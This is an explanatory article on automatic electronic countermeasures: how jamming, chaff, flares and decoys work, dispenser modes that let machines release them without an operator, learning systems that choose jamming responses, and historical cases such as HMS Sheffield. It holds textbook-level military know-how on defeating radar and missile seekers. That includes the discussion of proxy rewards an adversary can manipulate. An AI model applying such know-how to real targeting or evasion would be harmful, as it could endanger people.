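# Autonomous electronic attack and countermeasures: what a machine may start without an operator, and the risks

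## What electronic attack and countermeasures are, and which are already automatic

When a military aircraft's warning system reports a missile or a hostile radar in disputed airspace, either the crew or a computer starts the response. The response may be a radio signal that hides the aircraft, a false signal that makes it appear to be somewhere else, or a decoy released to draw the missile away. The crew may have only seconds to act, and the warning may be wrong. Air forces and navies therefore largely decide before the mission which responses the computer may start on its own.

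Electronic attack is the use of electromagnetic energy (radio waves, infrared or light) to block, disrupt or mislead an opponent's sensors or communications. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Warfare (EW) Policy* (2014) defines it more broadly, to include directed-energy weapons, anti-radiation weapons (missiles that home on a transmitting radar), and attacks on people as well as equipment. The directive separates electronic attack from electronic warfare support, which is the search for other people's signals, and from electronic protection, which keeps one's own equipment working. An aircraft defending itself against a missile mostly uses milder forms of electronic attack, together with objects such as flares. All of these defences are called countermeasures.

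### How the missiles find their targets

A radar transmits radio waves and receives their echoes. The echo's delay gives the target's distance, and the antenna's direction gives the target's bearing and height. Once it has picked out an aircraft, the radar can track it by measuring its position repeatedly while ignoring echoes from other distances and directions. A radar-guided missile steers by such measurements. In some designs, a radar on the ground or on the launching aircraft tracks the target and sends steering commands to the missile. In others, the missile uses its own receiver to home on the echoes, and some missiles carry a complete radar.

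All of these designs need a transmitter to illuminate the target. White (2012), in *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures*, a US Navy teaching text, notes that the signal can warn the target and that its frequency and pattern can reveal the type of radar. An aircraft's warning system consists of the receivers and sensors that report a threatening radar or an approaching missile. It identifies the radar by comparing the signal with a threat library, a stored list of known signals, each linked to an identity and a response.

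A heat-seeking missile steers by the infrared radiation from its target's engines and exhaust gases. A seeker in the missile's nose focuses this radiation on a detector and measures how far the source lies from the centre of its view, and the missile turns accordingly. Because the missile transmits nothing, the target gets no sign that a seeker is tracking it. The first indication may be the flash of the launch, and survival then depends, in White's words, on an effective countermeasure "within the next few seconds". The US Navy developed the first antiaircraft missile of this kind, the Sidewinder, in the late 1940s, and Nationalist Chinese pilots first used it in combat in 1958. Almost every country now has heat-seeking missiles.

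This difference matters when choosing whether a person or a machine starts the countermeasures. A radar may track an aircraft for a while before anyone fires, which can give the crew time to judge. Against a heat-seeking missile, the crew often has only the missile's flight time to respond. The warning is also less certain, because the sensor has to pick out a distant rocket motor against sunlight and other natural sources. White expects that designers will never fully solve the problem of detecting nearly every missile while keeping false alarms rare.

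### What each countermeasure does

Jamming means transmitting energy that hides the real signal from a receiver. The simplest form is noise. A radar receiver has to be very sensitive to detect a faint echo, so a modest transmitter on the right frequency can drown the echo out. The USAF Test Pilot School's *Electronic Combat Systems* (1989), which reprints a 1987 Air Force training pamphlet, explains two limits.

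The first limit is that jamming becomes less effective as the aircraft approaches the radar. The jammer's signal travels one way, so its strength at the radar falls as 1/*R*², where *R* is the distance between them. The radar's pulse travels out and back, so its echo falls as 1/*R*⁴. When the aircraft halves its distance to the radar, the jamming becomes four times as strong and the echo sixteen times as strong. At the burn-through range, the echo overtakes the jamming and the aircraft reappears on the screen. The second limit is that noise hides the aircraft's distance but reveals its direction, because the noise comes from the aircraft. According to the pamphlet, direction alone can be enough to guide a missile, so plain noise is not fully effective against radars that direct weapons.

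Deception means transmitting or reflecting false signals so that a sensor reports something untrue. A deception jammer receives a radar's pulse, alters it and sends it back. If the false echo is stronger than the real one, the radar may track it instead, and the jammer can then gradually shift the false echo until the radar is tracking empty sky. Other jammers make many false aircraft appear at once, so that the operator cannot tell how many are real. Deception works best when the jammer's designer knows how the particular radar tracks targets, which is one reason armed forces collect each other's signals in peacetime.

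Chaff is a cloud of thin reflecting fibres that creates false radar echoes. The fibres are half as long as the radar's wavelength, which makes them reflect very efficiently, and one small bundle can return a larger echo than an aircraft. British bomber crews first used it in quantity over Hamburg on the night of 24–25 July 1943. Each of 791 aircraft dropped a bundle of 2,000 foil strips every minute, and the Test Pilot School credits the chaff with cutting losses from 5.4 to 1.5 per cent. Those crews released it by hand on a schedule. A modern aircraft under attack can instead release a short burst when a radar is tracking it, usually while turning hard, to break the track.

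A flare is a burning or heat-emitting cartridge that draws a heat-seeking missile away. It has to offer the seeker a more attractive source than the aircraft does. Most heat-seeking missiles cannot search for a target again after launch, so once the flare has pulled the seeker's view off the aircraft, White explains, the flare has defeated the missile. There are also infrared jammers. These stay on the aircraft and shine a varying light, in newer models a laser, into the seeker, which then produces a steering error. A decoy is a towed, launched or free-flying object that imitates the protected aircraft or ship. Some carry reflectors that enlarge their echo, and some carry small jammers, so that their behaviour resembles that of an aircraft as well as their size. (Engineers often call flares decoys too.)

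Ships use similar defences against anti-ship missiles. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (2025), the US Navy's SEWIP Block 3, an upgrade to an older shipboard system, combines early detection, signal analysis and "soft-kill" defence, which misleads a missile instead of shooting it down.

None of these measures works for ever. Radar designers responded to jamming with radars that change frequency quickly, and missile designers responded to flares with seekers that can tell a flare from an engine. White thinks that engineers can defeat any missile design, given time and information, but that defence designers still do not know the details of many newer missiles.

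All the uses described so far are self-protection when they defend the platform that carries them. Support jamming protects other aircraft. A stand-off jammer hides the strike force from a distance, staying outside the range at which the defending radars could burn through its noise, while an escort jammer flies in with the strike force. Self-protection responds to a particular threat to a particular aircraft, often at very short notice. Support jamming covers a wide area for a long time, affects many receivers that threaten nobody on board, and follows a plan that people can review beforehand. The main argument for automatic release is that operators lack time to decide, and this applies much less to support jamming.

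### Manual, consent and automatic modes

The AN/ALE-47 is a widely used American dispenser that ejects chaff, flares and small expendable jammers from aircraft and helicopters. BAE Systems' *ALE-47 Airborne Countermeasures Dispenser System*, the manufacturer's product page, reports more than 4,000 systems on 37 types of aircraft in 30 countries. The dispenser receives warnings from other equipment on board. BAE Systems' *ALE-47 Airborne countermeasures dispenser system* (2016), a brochure, lists dozens of compatible radar, missile and laser warning receivers.

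Symetrics Industries' *AN/ALE-47 CMDS*, a brochure from the US government's prime contractor for the system, divides each release into three steps: judging the threat, selecting the response (which cartridges, how many, in what pattern and when) and releasing it. The system's modes differ in who or what performs each step.

| Mode | Judges the threat | Selects the response | Releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
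| Manual | Crew | Crew, from stored programs | Crew |
| Consent ("semi-automatic" in the brochure) | Computer | Computer | Crew |
| Automatic | Computer | Computer | Computer |

In manual mode, the operator starts the response. In consent mode, the machine proposes a response and the operator approves it, and in automatic mode the machine starts it alone. A fourth setting, bypass, lets the crew release cartridges directly if the computer fails. Even in manual mode, the crew picks from a few programs that specialists wrote on the ground, so in every mode specialists have made a good part of the decision before the flight.

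A switch's label does not reliably show what the machine may do. *TM 1-1520-240-10*, the US Army operator's manual for the Chinook transport helicopter, describes the SEMI and AUTO positions in the same way. In both, the crew can release flares by hand, and the system also releases them "without operator action" when the missile detector reports a threat. A note elsewhere in the manual attributes SEMI's behaviour to the programming at the time and adds that it depends on a second switch, which connects the missile detector to the dispenser. The Army's maintenance manual, *TM 55-1520-240-23-10*, also describes automatic release in both positions. A pilot who knew only the contractor's brochure and chose SEMI to keep the final say would not have had it. Anyone reviewing a release from such an aircraft needs to know the positions of both switches and the version of the program.

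The Chinook manual also shows how people restrict a machine that can act alone. Crews are to set the dispenser to off or standby for take-off and landing, and separate switches block individual types of cartridge. These are simple standing limits, which are bounds people set before the mission on place, time, frequency, power and type of response. They are meant to prevent a wrong release, which is a countermeasure started against no threat, against the wrong threat or in the wrong place.

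### Fixed programs and learning systems

Automatic release does not require artificial intelligence, and armed forces have used it for decades. In the early 1950s the US Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, planned to fit its B-47s with automatic jammers against the radars of guns and fighters. It never bought them in quantity because it preferred jammers that covered more frequencies at once. Some of its support aircraft carried several jammers that ran unattended, while others carried three operators in a special capsule, according to the USAF Test Pilot School. An unattended jammer of that period transmitted across a band for as long as it was on, without making any choices.

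Sensor-triggered release came later. The AN/ALE-39, the forerunner of the AN/ALE-47, could work with a missile warning sensor that "automatically initiates flare ejection", according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reference page *AN/ALE-39 Counter Measure Dispenser System (CMDS)*. Automation also extended to jamming. An Army equipment guide in the FAS archive describes the AN/ALQ-136 as an automatic jammer against tracking radars. By the late 1990s the AN/ALE-47 was in full-rate production with what its managers called smart dispensing. Crews were slower to accept it than the managers hoped. An account of the programme, also kept by FAS, records that the older dispenser's unreliability had become "entrenched in the operator's mindset" and that building confidence in the new one would remain a challenge. The older model had logged 141 incidents of things falling off aircraft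 in ten years. That total is not broken down by cause, so it is evidence about the equipment and not about automatic release.

All of these machines ran fixed programs, which people wrote before the mission and which give the same response to the same input. The AN/ALE-47 is one example, though BAE Systems advertises it as so advanced that "it thinks for itself". In the Chinook installation, according to *TM 1-1520-240-10*, a central processor takes the missile detector's data, works out the response and sends the firing command, using a data file that the user programs. It does this without an operator, but it can respond only in ways the file allows.

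This makes a fixed program easy to check but weak against anything new. Countermeasures had the same weakness before they used software. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American reconnaissance found that the Soviet anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba used a newer radar than those in other countries allied to the Soviet Union, and neither the B-52 bombers nor the Navy's carrier aircraft had a countermeasure for it. The Air Force approved a programme to equip the B-52s within a week, which was fast but would have been too slow for a crew already in the air. Modern radars make the problem worse, because their operators can change the signal by reprogramming the set.

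A learning system is software that learns from data how to respond, either before or during the mission. Using such software is called cognitive electronic warfare. If the learning stops before take-off, the software may still give the same response to the same signal, but nobody can look that response up in a file because nobody wrote it down. If the learning continues in flight, the response to the same signal may change from one hour to the next, so a reviewer would need a record of what the system had learned by the moment of release.

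Research of this kind goes back at least to a 2010 project by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. The project targeted hostile radios and the mobile phones used to set off roadside bombs. Its system was meant to detect an unfamiliar signal, learn how to jam it and then measure whether the jamming had worked. A second project, in 2012, targeted radars with unknown behaviour. In 2024 the US Air Force gave Southwest Research Institute a $6.4 million contract for algorithms that recognise radar signals missing from existing threat libraries.

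Haigh and Andrusenko, in *Cognitive electronic warfare*, an article based on their textbook, argue that a system has to keep learning during the mission, because no laboratory can collect data on every situation it will meet. In their working example, one part quickly picks a strategy and another learns from the results how well each strategy performs. They report that it did well under unfamiliar jamming even with no initial training data. This demonstrates learning at the necessary speed, but the system was protecting friendly radio links, where a bad choice means some lost messages. Its success is weak evidence that a system could choose well when deciding whom to jam or when to fire a flare.

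As of December 2025, according to the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, some learning tools were in test and evaluation, but full integration and operational use "has not happened yet". The magazine may not know of secret programmes. Still, if an aircraft reportedly released flares by itself, it is reasonable to assume that it used a fixed program unless there is evidence of a learning system.

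### Two views of automatic release

Developers' first argument for automation is speed. Haigh and Andrusenko hold that electronic warfare demands decisions faster than people can make them, and involves more inputs and options than people can take in and compare. BAE Systems claims that the automatic setting of its dispenser "maximizes protection", but its product page gives no test results. White's account of the heat-seeking missile is better evidence, because it comes from a Navy engineer who was not selling a dispenser and rests on the physics of a target that gets no earlier warning. The second argument is that these responses are mostly defensive and non-lethal, as when a flare protects the aircraft that carries it. The 1987 Air Force pamphlet classes measures that do not directly seek destruction as disruptive and describes their effects as reversible. US policy on autonomous weapons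 also allows more latitude for non-lethal electronic attack on equipment than for lethal force. If the second argument is right, an unnecessary release usually wastes a cartridge, while a late one can mean the loss of the aircraft and everyone in it.

Critics reply that a non-lethal response can still kill bystanders or start a fight, since deception can divert weapons onto other people. A USAF Test Pilot School pamphlet notes that defenders may fire at the false targets that chaff creates. It also says that the bombing of Dublin, in neutral Ireland, on the night of 30–31 May 1941 "may have been" an unintended result of a British linguist transmitting false orders to German bomber crews. The pamphlet offers no proof, and because a person gave those orders, the case illustrates the danger of deception but not of automation. The pamphlet also records that Britain held back from jamming German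 radio communications until November 1941 because it feared retaliation. The Chinook manual warns that any expendable countermeasure can cause injury, and the U.S. Navy's *Air Expendable Countermeasures*, a budget document, lists a special training chaff that does not interfere with civil aviation radars, which suggests that operational chaff can. Critics object to the automatic mode because it removes the one person who might have noticed an airliner, a friendly aircraft or a border before the response began.

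## How a machine gets from a warning to a response

In automatic mode, the equipment identifies the source of a signal and starts the response without anyone on board checking whether the signal comes from a missile battery or an airliner. It receives signals, sorts the pulses by source, matches each source to the threat library, ranks the threats, chooses a response and releases it. Some systems then monitor whether the threat changes its behaviour. An error at an early step can make every later step look correct, so anyone reviewing a wrong release has to trace the error back to the step where it began.

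Suppose an aircraft is flying along a disputed coast, within range of a harbour surveillance radar, an airliner's weather radar and a missile battery's tracking radar.

### From pulses to a ranked list of threats

The aircraft's receivers pick up pulses from all three radars, mixed with signals from friendly aircraft and ships. In *Cognitive RF Systems*, a lecture for engineers, Haigh (2026) gives a petabyte (a million gigabytes) a minute as an example of the data flow. The receivers can miss a signal that is weak, blocked by a hill, drowned out by the aircraft's own jammer, or sent while they are listening on another frequency. A missed signal doesn't appear on the display, so the crew cannot notice the error at the time. They discover it when a missile arrives without warning, or analysts find it later by comparing the aircraft's recording with another aircraft's.

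Next, software sorts the pulses. It groups those that share a direction, frequency and length, then looks for a regular interval between them, because many radars transmit in a repeating pattern. This produces a description of each source. *Modelling and Simulation of Cognitive Electronic Attack* (Zhang, Si and Wang, 2020) uses a description with eight entries, including the source's position, the length and spacing of its pulses, what it is currently doing and how dangerous it is. The software may mistake a radar that keeps changing its frequency or pulse spacing for several radars. The crew would then see a cluster of contacts in one direction, some of them appearing and disappearing. The software may also merge two similar radars in the same direction into one, an error that is harder to spot because the display looks tidy.

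The computer then compares each description with the threat library. If the harbour radar's frequency and pulse spacing fall within the range stored for the missile radar, the computer may identify it as the missile radar and give the crew a false alarm. The display shows wrong and right matches in the same way. The best clues to an error come from outside the signal, such as a supposed missile battery moving at the speed of an airliner or standing where no one has ever reported one.

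The computer then ranks the threats, because a jammer has limited power and a dispenser has limited cartridges. Zhang and colleagues score a radar by its activity: 0 for searching, 30 for tracking, 70 for identifying a target and 100 for guiding a weapon. Experts chose these scores, and a different panel might have chosen others. If the computer misreads what a radar is doing, or the scores suit a different kind of mission, it directs countermeasures at the wrong threat. The recording would show the aircraft jamming a radar that was only searching while another radar was tracking the aircraft.

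The chain is shorter against a heat-seeking missile because there is no radar signal to sort or look up. If the missile detector gives a false alarm, a fixed program like the Chinook's has few later steps that could catch the error before it releases flares.

### From the list to a release

A fixed program looks up the stored response. That response can fail even when the identification is correct, because the owner may have modified the radar since specialists wrote the entry. The sign of failure is that the radar keeps tracking the aircraft as before.

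Release is the easiest step to check. A cartridge may fail to fire, a safety switch may block it, or the jammer may point the wrong way. Ground crew can compare the recorded commands with the cartridges left in the dispenser.

Unlike a fixed program, a learning system must then keep watching the threat, because it learns from the result. Haigh describes this last step as comparing expected effects with observed ones. In JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, she says that military operations have historically been slow to monitor whether their actions have the intended effect. An error in this step means the system credits a response with an effect it did not cause, or fails to credit it with one it did. The aircraft's recording may not reveal the error, because it comes from the same sensors that caused it.

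### Why threat libraries fail

A threat library contains only signals that somebody has already recorded and analysed. This worked fairly well while a radar's signal depended on its hardware, because the owner had to rebuild the radar to change it. Reprogrammable radars can change their signals without being rebuilt, and DARPA expects future ones to sense interference and adapt to it as well. Armed forces can also keep some settings unused in peacetime so that no foreign receiver can record them.

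The library can fail by finding no match, which leaves the computer with no specific response, or by returning the nearest known radar, along with a response designed for that radar instead of the one detected. The second failure is worse for the crew because the display shows an identified threat and the aircraft appears to be dealing with it.

Updating the library takes time. In C4ISRNET's *What is the difference between adaptive and cognitive electronic warfare* (2016), Josh Niedzwiecki of BAE Systems said that troops traditionally collected evidence of a new signal and sent it to a laboratory, and the countermeasure reached the aircraft months later. According to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017), a new preprogrammed countermeasure could take years to develop.

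In 2016 the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of outside scientists whose findings are not binding, examined this gap in a study called "Responding to Uncertain or Adaptive Threats in Electronic Warfare". The board's chair, Werner Dahm, told reporters that December that American forces could no longer count on knowing in advance what a radar's signal would look like or how to respond to it. He said the slow process had been good enough in the Cold War, when there were very few adversary systems.

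Dahm also distinguished between two remedies that people tended to confuse. An adaptive system can keep operating at a basic level when signals change. A cognitive one could enter an area knowing nothing about the opponent's equipment, work out how it behaves and quickly devise a countermeasure. He called the cognitive system the "Holy Grail", but thought fairly simple adaptation offered surprisingly large benefits and could be achieved much sooner.

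The board raised this concern ten years ago, and the Air Force had not solved the problem by 2023. In the RAND study *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) examined the organisation that gathers intelligence on hostile signals and updates the aircraft. They concluded that new threats required much faster updates than it was designed to deliver.

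One answer is to speed up the updates and have people keep writing the responses. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Angry Kitten’ EW Pod Tested on Search-and-Rescue HC-130*, an Air National Guard and Reserve test centre tested a jamming pod against simulated ships and ground sites, and in the same evaluations worked on reprogramming electronic warfare equipment by satellite link in near real time. Specialists could then review a new response before an aircraft uses it, but this requires a working link and someone else to have already seen the new signal. NATO's CESMO standard lets allies share such observations as they happen, but Haigh told JED that the United States has largely failed to adopt it. She thinks permission to share is harder to obtain than the technology.

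Even a fast update may come too late for the first aircraft that meets a new radar. Unfamiliar emitters can be lethal in less than a minute, Haigh told a conference panel, according to Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial*. This short time is the argument for letting the aircraft work out its own response.

### Learning as a decision problem

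Haigh defines a cognitive system as one that understands and predicts the signals around it, makes decisions towards a goal and learns from its own actions, fast enough for the mission and with little human supervision. She treats cognition as a scale, from a system that looks up its response to one that copes with unknown conditions and learns from its mistakes. She advises developers to move along the scale in small increments. Buyers should therefore ask which steps of the chain a product has learned to perform, because a machine that combines learned identification with a fixed response is very different from one that invents its own jamming.

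Engineers usually describe the learned choice of response in terms of states, actions and rewards. The state is what the system observes about the threat, for example that a radar is tracking the aircraft. The actions are the responses it can choose from. The reward is a number it receives after acting, which is high if the response appears to have worked. For each combination of state and action the system keeps a score, *Q*, which estimates the reward that the action will bring. After each attempt it moves the score part of the way towards the reward it received:

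*Q* ← *Q* + *α*(*r* − *Q*)

Here *r* is the reward, and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far a single result can move the score. Suppose a false signal has a score of *Q* = 0.5 against a tracking radar, and *α* = 0.2. The aircraft transmits the signal, the radar loses track, and the system receives *r* = 1. The new score is 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If the same signal fails next time, *r* = 0 and the score falls to 0.6 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.48.

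At this rate, a response that starts at 0.5 needs eight successes in a row to pass 0.9. A larger *α* would require fewer successes but give more weight to a single lucky result. Real encounters may not allow eight attempts, and Haigh warns that a radar's rare modes may kill the crew before the system has observed them more than once. Her solution is to combine learning with what engineers already know about the physics, and to train most of the model before the mission. The system then freezes that part and retrains only a small final stage in flight. A reviewer also has less to reconstruct afterward, because most of the model did not change during the flight.

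Zhang and colleagues, who studied the jammer's side, tested a fuller version of this method entirely in simulation. Their jammer chose among seven types of jamming against one radar, which could be in any of four states (searching, tracking, identifying or guiding). The reward depended on how far the radar's threat score fell. To credit a response for what it made possible later, the researchers also added to each reward 0.8 times the best score available in the radar's next state. They set *α* at 0.3 and allowed up to 10,000 rounds.

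The simulated jammer settled on the first type of jamming in all four states. In the searching state, that type scored about 483 and the lowest-scoring type 391. The researchers had set the first type as the most effective and scaled the others down in equal steps, to one seventh of its strength. The result is therefore a reasonable check on whether the algorithm can find the most effective type, but it is not evidence of how a real radar would react. The whole experiment took about 5.2 seconds, which the researchers considered a little slow for real-time use.

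### When the reward is misleading

The designer wants the missile to miss. The aircraft cannot measure this in time to learn from it, so the designer rewards a proxy that the aircraft can measure, usually a change in the radar's signal. The signal can change even if the missile will still hit, or stay the same even if it will miss.

A radar that goes quiet may have lost its target. Its crew may also have switched it off to avoid an anti-radiation missile or passed the target to another radar, or the missile fired at the aircraft may have come close enough to steer by its own radar. In the last case, the learning system records a success even though the aircraft is in more danger than before. The opposite error happens when deception works well, because a radar tracking a false echo is still tracking, and its signal may look much the same from the aircraft. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge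 that effective jamming can leave a radar in its tracking state, yet their scoring treats an unchanged threat as a failure.

Their simulation also rewarded the jammer for luck. The radar moved between states according to probabilities supplied by experts, which were the same for every type of jamming. A radar guiding a weapon dropped back to tracking or searching three times in ten, whatever the jammer chose, and the jammer received a reward each time. A real system would also struggle to tell whether its jamming had caused a change, since radars change what they are doing for many reasons and an aircraft in danger cannot stop jamming to see what would have happened anyway.

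A radar crew who knew that the jammer counted silence as success could switch off whenever it tried a weak response, and so train it to prefer that response. Haigh concedes in the JED interview that no system is foolproof against an adversary, and recommends more varied training data. She cites a 2017 study in which researchers put sticky notes on stop signs and fooled a program meant to recognise them, a failure she blames on a narrow set of training examples. Varied examples should help a system recognise unfamiliar signals, but it is less clear how they would help when the opponent controls the feedback during the mission.

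Designers can check the reward against evidence from a different source, such as the aircraft's missile detector or another aircraft's receivers. This makes a false success less likely, but does not show what caused a real one.

### Experiments on live opponents

A system that always chose the response with the highest score might never discover a better one. In the worked example, it would keep choosing the false signal that reached 0.6 over an untried response with a score of 0.5, even if the untried one would succeed nine times out of ten. Designers therefore make the system choose at random some of the time, which they call exploration.

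Zhang and colleagues set the exploration rate at 10 per cent. In flight, a machine using this rate would choose about one response in ten at random against a live opponent. Over 20 responses, there would be an 88 per cent chance of at least one random choice. A random choice among seven types sometimes picks the best known response anyway, so the aircraft would depart from that response about 8.6 per cent of the time. A crew member who saw an odd response could not tell from the response alone whether the machine had a reason for it, so the recording has to show which responses were random.

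Against a radar that the library covers well, a random response gives up a proven defence for information that may benefit only later flights. The risk is easier to justify against an unknown radar, because the crew has no proven defence to give up. Dahm described a cognitive system as one that deliberately provokes the opponent's equipment, looks at what comes back and tries a few signals until one works. It is hard to see how else a machine could counter a wholly unfamiliar radar. A single exploration rate for every situation therefore seems a poor design. The people who set the standing limits could forbid random choices once a known radar is guiding a weapon, and could remove from the list any response they would not accept as an experiment.

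The opponent may be learning too. Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, studied the radar's side, also in simulation. Their radar divides each pulse into several parts and picks a frequency for each, and the jammer tries to guess those frequencies. It spoils only the parts it guesses correctly, which in one illustrated exchange were two out of four. Like a learning jammer, the radar sees only the result of its own choice and has to estimate what the other choices would have produced.

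Liu and colleagues measure the radar's performance by its regret, the gap between its total losses and those of the best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight. For one of their two algorithms, they prove that regret over *N* pulses grows roughly as √*N*. The limit on average regret per pulse therefore falls to about a tenth as the radar goes from 100 pulses to 10,000. Their second algorithm models how the jammer reacts to recent exchanges. In the simulations, both algorithms learned faster and resisted jamming better than standard learning methods.

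Zhang and colleagues assumed a radar that behaves the same way throughout, so the jammer's scores from earlier rounds remain valid. Against a radar like the one Liu and colleagues simulated, old scores go out of date, and a jammer that always repeats its most successful response gives the radar a pattern to learn.

### What DARPA's two programmes achieved

DARPA paid for two attempts to move learned countermeasures out of simulation. The first, Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), was a 2010 project against hostile radios and mobile phones. DARPA's programme page, *BLADE*, lists it as complete. The project dealt only with wireless communications, so its results do not carry over directly to the radars that guide missiles.

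Lockheed Martin announced the main public result in June 2016, in a press release that RF Globalnet published as *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016). Engineers flew the learning software for several hours in a modified Piper Navajo, a small twin-engined aircraft, at a government test site. The system detected, analysed and jammed test signals from military radios, mobile phones and data links while more than 25 people from government organisations watched. The company claims that the programme countered new signals "in minutes, not months", though a few minutes is a long time for an aircraft under missile attack. The press release gives no success rate and no figure for how often the system jammed the wrong signal, which anyone deciding on automatic release would need most.

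The second programme, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC), was the 2012 project against unfamiliar radars. BAE Systems announced its first contract in *Revolutionary Electronic Warfare Technology to Detect and Counter Emerging Radar Threats* (2013). DARPA wanted software that could pick out an unknown radar among hostile, friendly and neutral signals, assess the threat it posed, and create and transmit a countermeasure. The software would then measure its success from "over-the-air observable threat behaviors". This is a proxy reward of the kind just described, and DARPA had little choice but to use one, because an aircraft cannot observe what happens inside an enemy radar.

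DARPA reported that by the end of fiscal year 2016, prototypes had worked against unexpected or ambiguous radar signals in a laboratory that connected real equipment to simulated signals. BAE Systems reported a similar success in *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016) and planned to test against the most advanced radars in the American inventory next. Those radars would be a demanding test, but they may not behave like an opponent's.

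DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018) lists open-air tests of ARC planned for 2018 but gives no results. It shows the programme's funding falling from $19.5 million in 2017 to $4.2 million in 2018 and then to nothing, because the work was complete and was passing to the Air Force, Marine Corps and Navy. The public record therefore supports the claim that ARC worked in the laboratory, but it doesn't establish how well the software performed in the air or whether any aircraft now uses it to choose a response without an operator.

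### What was in service by 2026

Recent products mostly apply learning to the earlier steps of the chain. Raytheon's Cognitive Algorithm Deployment System (CADS) is an add-on for a radar warning receiver carried by the F-16 fighter. TWZ's *AI-Enabled Cognitive Electronic Warfare Capability Plugs Into F-16’s Existing Radar Warning Receiver* (2025), which draws on an interview with a Raytheon executive, presents it as part of a move towards equipment that adapts by itself to threats missing from the library. Deepwave, which developed CADS with Raytheon, says in a press release carried by CoastTV that the system identifies threats and ranks them by priority, and claims that the US Air National Guard has deployed it on its F-16s. If so, learning software is in service for matching and ranking, although the only evidence comes from a company that sells it.

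Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in February that a learned model had identified emitters during an F-35 test flight in Nevada and shown its identification on the pilot's display. Engineers then labelled new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. The learning took place on the ground, where people could in principle examine the new model before take-off, and the pilot still chose the response. But a wrong identification would mislead a pilot too, and it would lead to a wrong response sooner if the same model fed an automatic dispenser. A reviewer should therefore not call a release "fixed program" merely because the dispenser's part of the chain was fixed.

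None of these accounts describes a learning system that chose and started a response by itself on an operational mission. That agrees with Military & Aerospace Electronics' judgement in December 2025 that full operational use had yet to come. Haigh, a consultant in the field, blames buying procedures, contracts and divisions between the services more than any gap in the science. She is probably right that these cause delays, but her explanation assumes that the technology has largely been shown to work, and neither BLADE nor ARC has published the error rates needed to show that.

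She also thinks people are too quick to insist that AI will never make decisions in the field. Shephard Media reported that she counts the Kalman filter, a method of estimating a system's parameters, as a form of machine learning. Radars have used Kalman filters to follow targets for decades, so by her definition AI has long made decisions in the field. The comparison works for the early steps of the chain, where software estimates what is out there. It is much weaker for the choice of response, because a Kalman filter does not test actions on an opponent to see what happens.

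## Comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of a false alarm

An operator's approval is useful only if it leaves enough time for the countermeasure to work before the missile arrives. The time available for approval is the missile's flight time, minus the time the warning system takes to detect the launch and the time the countermeasure needs to work.

Two invented attacks illustrate how long a crew might have to decide whether to use countermeasures. A heat-seeking missile fired from 3 km away and averaging 600 metres per second arrives in 5 seconds. If the warning system takes 1 second to recognise it, and the flares take 1.5 seconds to ignite, fall clear and draw the seeker away, the crew has 2.5 seconds to decide. A radar-guided missile fired from 40 km away and averaging 1,000 metres per second arrives in 40 seconds. If detection takes 5 seconds, and breaking the track with chaff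 and a hard turn takes 10, the crew has 25 seconds.

In laboratory tests, people press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on. Drivers surprised by an obstacle typically take one to two seconds to brake. Both groups have only one thing to do, whereas a pilot in consent mode has to notice the machine's proposal, judge whether the warning is real and press a switch, perhaps while flying low or talking on the radio. Two seconds would be quick, so 2.5 seconds is barely enough, but 25 seconds should be ample. There may therefore be time to ask the crew to approve the machine's response, even against the unfamiliar radars that Haigh warns about.

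With these figures, automatic release has an advantage over a crew only against heat-seeking missiles fired from between about 1.6 and 2.7 km away. A crew that needs 2 seconds to react can answer a missile fired from 2.7 km or more, because 600 × (1 + 1.5 + 2) = 2,700 metres. A machine that reacts in a tenth of a second can answer one fired from about 1.6 km or more, and both are too slow for anything closer. If a busy crew takes 4 seconds, the outer limit moves out to 3.9 km and the band roughly doubles in width. A commander who knows how long crews take in a simulator, and from what distance local opponents usually fire, can estimate how many launches would fall inside this band.

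Radar-guided missiles can also leave too little time. If the crew's first sign of attack is the missile's own radar switching on 10 km away, they have only 10 seconds, but detection and the countermeasure need 15 in this example.

### HMS Sheffield

The two best-known cases for faster defences are attacks on ships. Aircraft hit the British destroyer HMS Sheffield in 1982 and the American frigate USS Stark in 1987 with Exocets, French anti-ship missiles that fly low over the sea. No person, fixed program or learning system started a countermeasure on either ship.

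On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, HMS Sheffield was one of three destroyers screening the British task force when two Argentine aircraft attacked. Twenty of her crew died. Hansard's *HC Deb 10 November 2000 vol 356 c414W* (2000), a defence minister's written answer to the British Parliament, gives the timing. About 13 minutes before Sheffield was hit, the aircraft carrier HMS Invincible detected a contact about 180 miles away that could have been the attackers. The force had seen many spurious radar contacts in the previous few days, and officers judged this to be another. About six minutes before the hit, the destroyer HMS Glasgow detected the attacking aircraft's radar and alerted the other ships, which gave Sheffield five minutes' warning.

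Sheffield's own receivers did not confirm it. An earlier ministerial answer in Hansard, *HC Deb 09 June 1986 vol 99 cc58-9W* (1986), explains that she was using a satellite transmitter that interfered with her warning equipment, and that her surveillance radar also failed to detect the attackers at first. By the time her crew understood the threat, they could no longer respond.

The Navy's Board of Inquiry was harsher on the crew. Beedall, in *Peace and the Royal Navy*, quotes its view that with quick and correct reactions "it might have been possible to frustrate the attack". The officer in charge of the operations room failed to react to Glasgow's report. Nobody called the captain or fired chaff. The air defence officer and his assistant had left the room.

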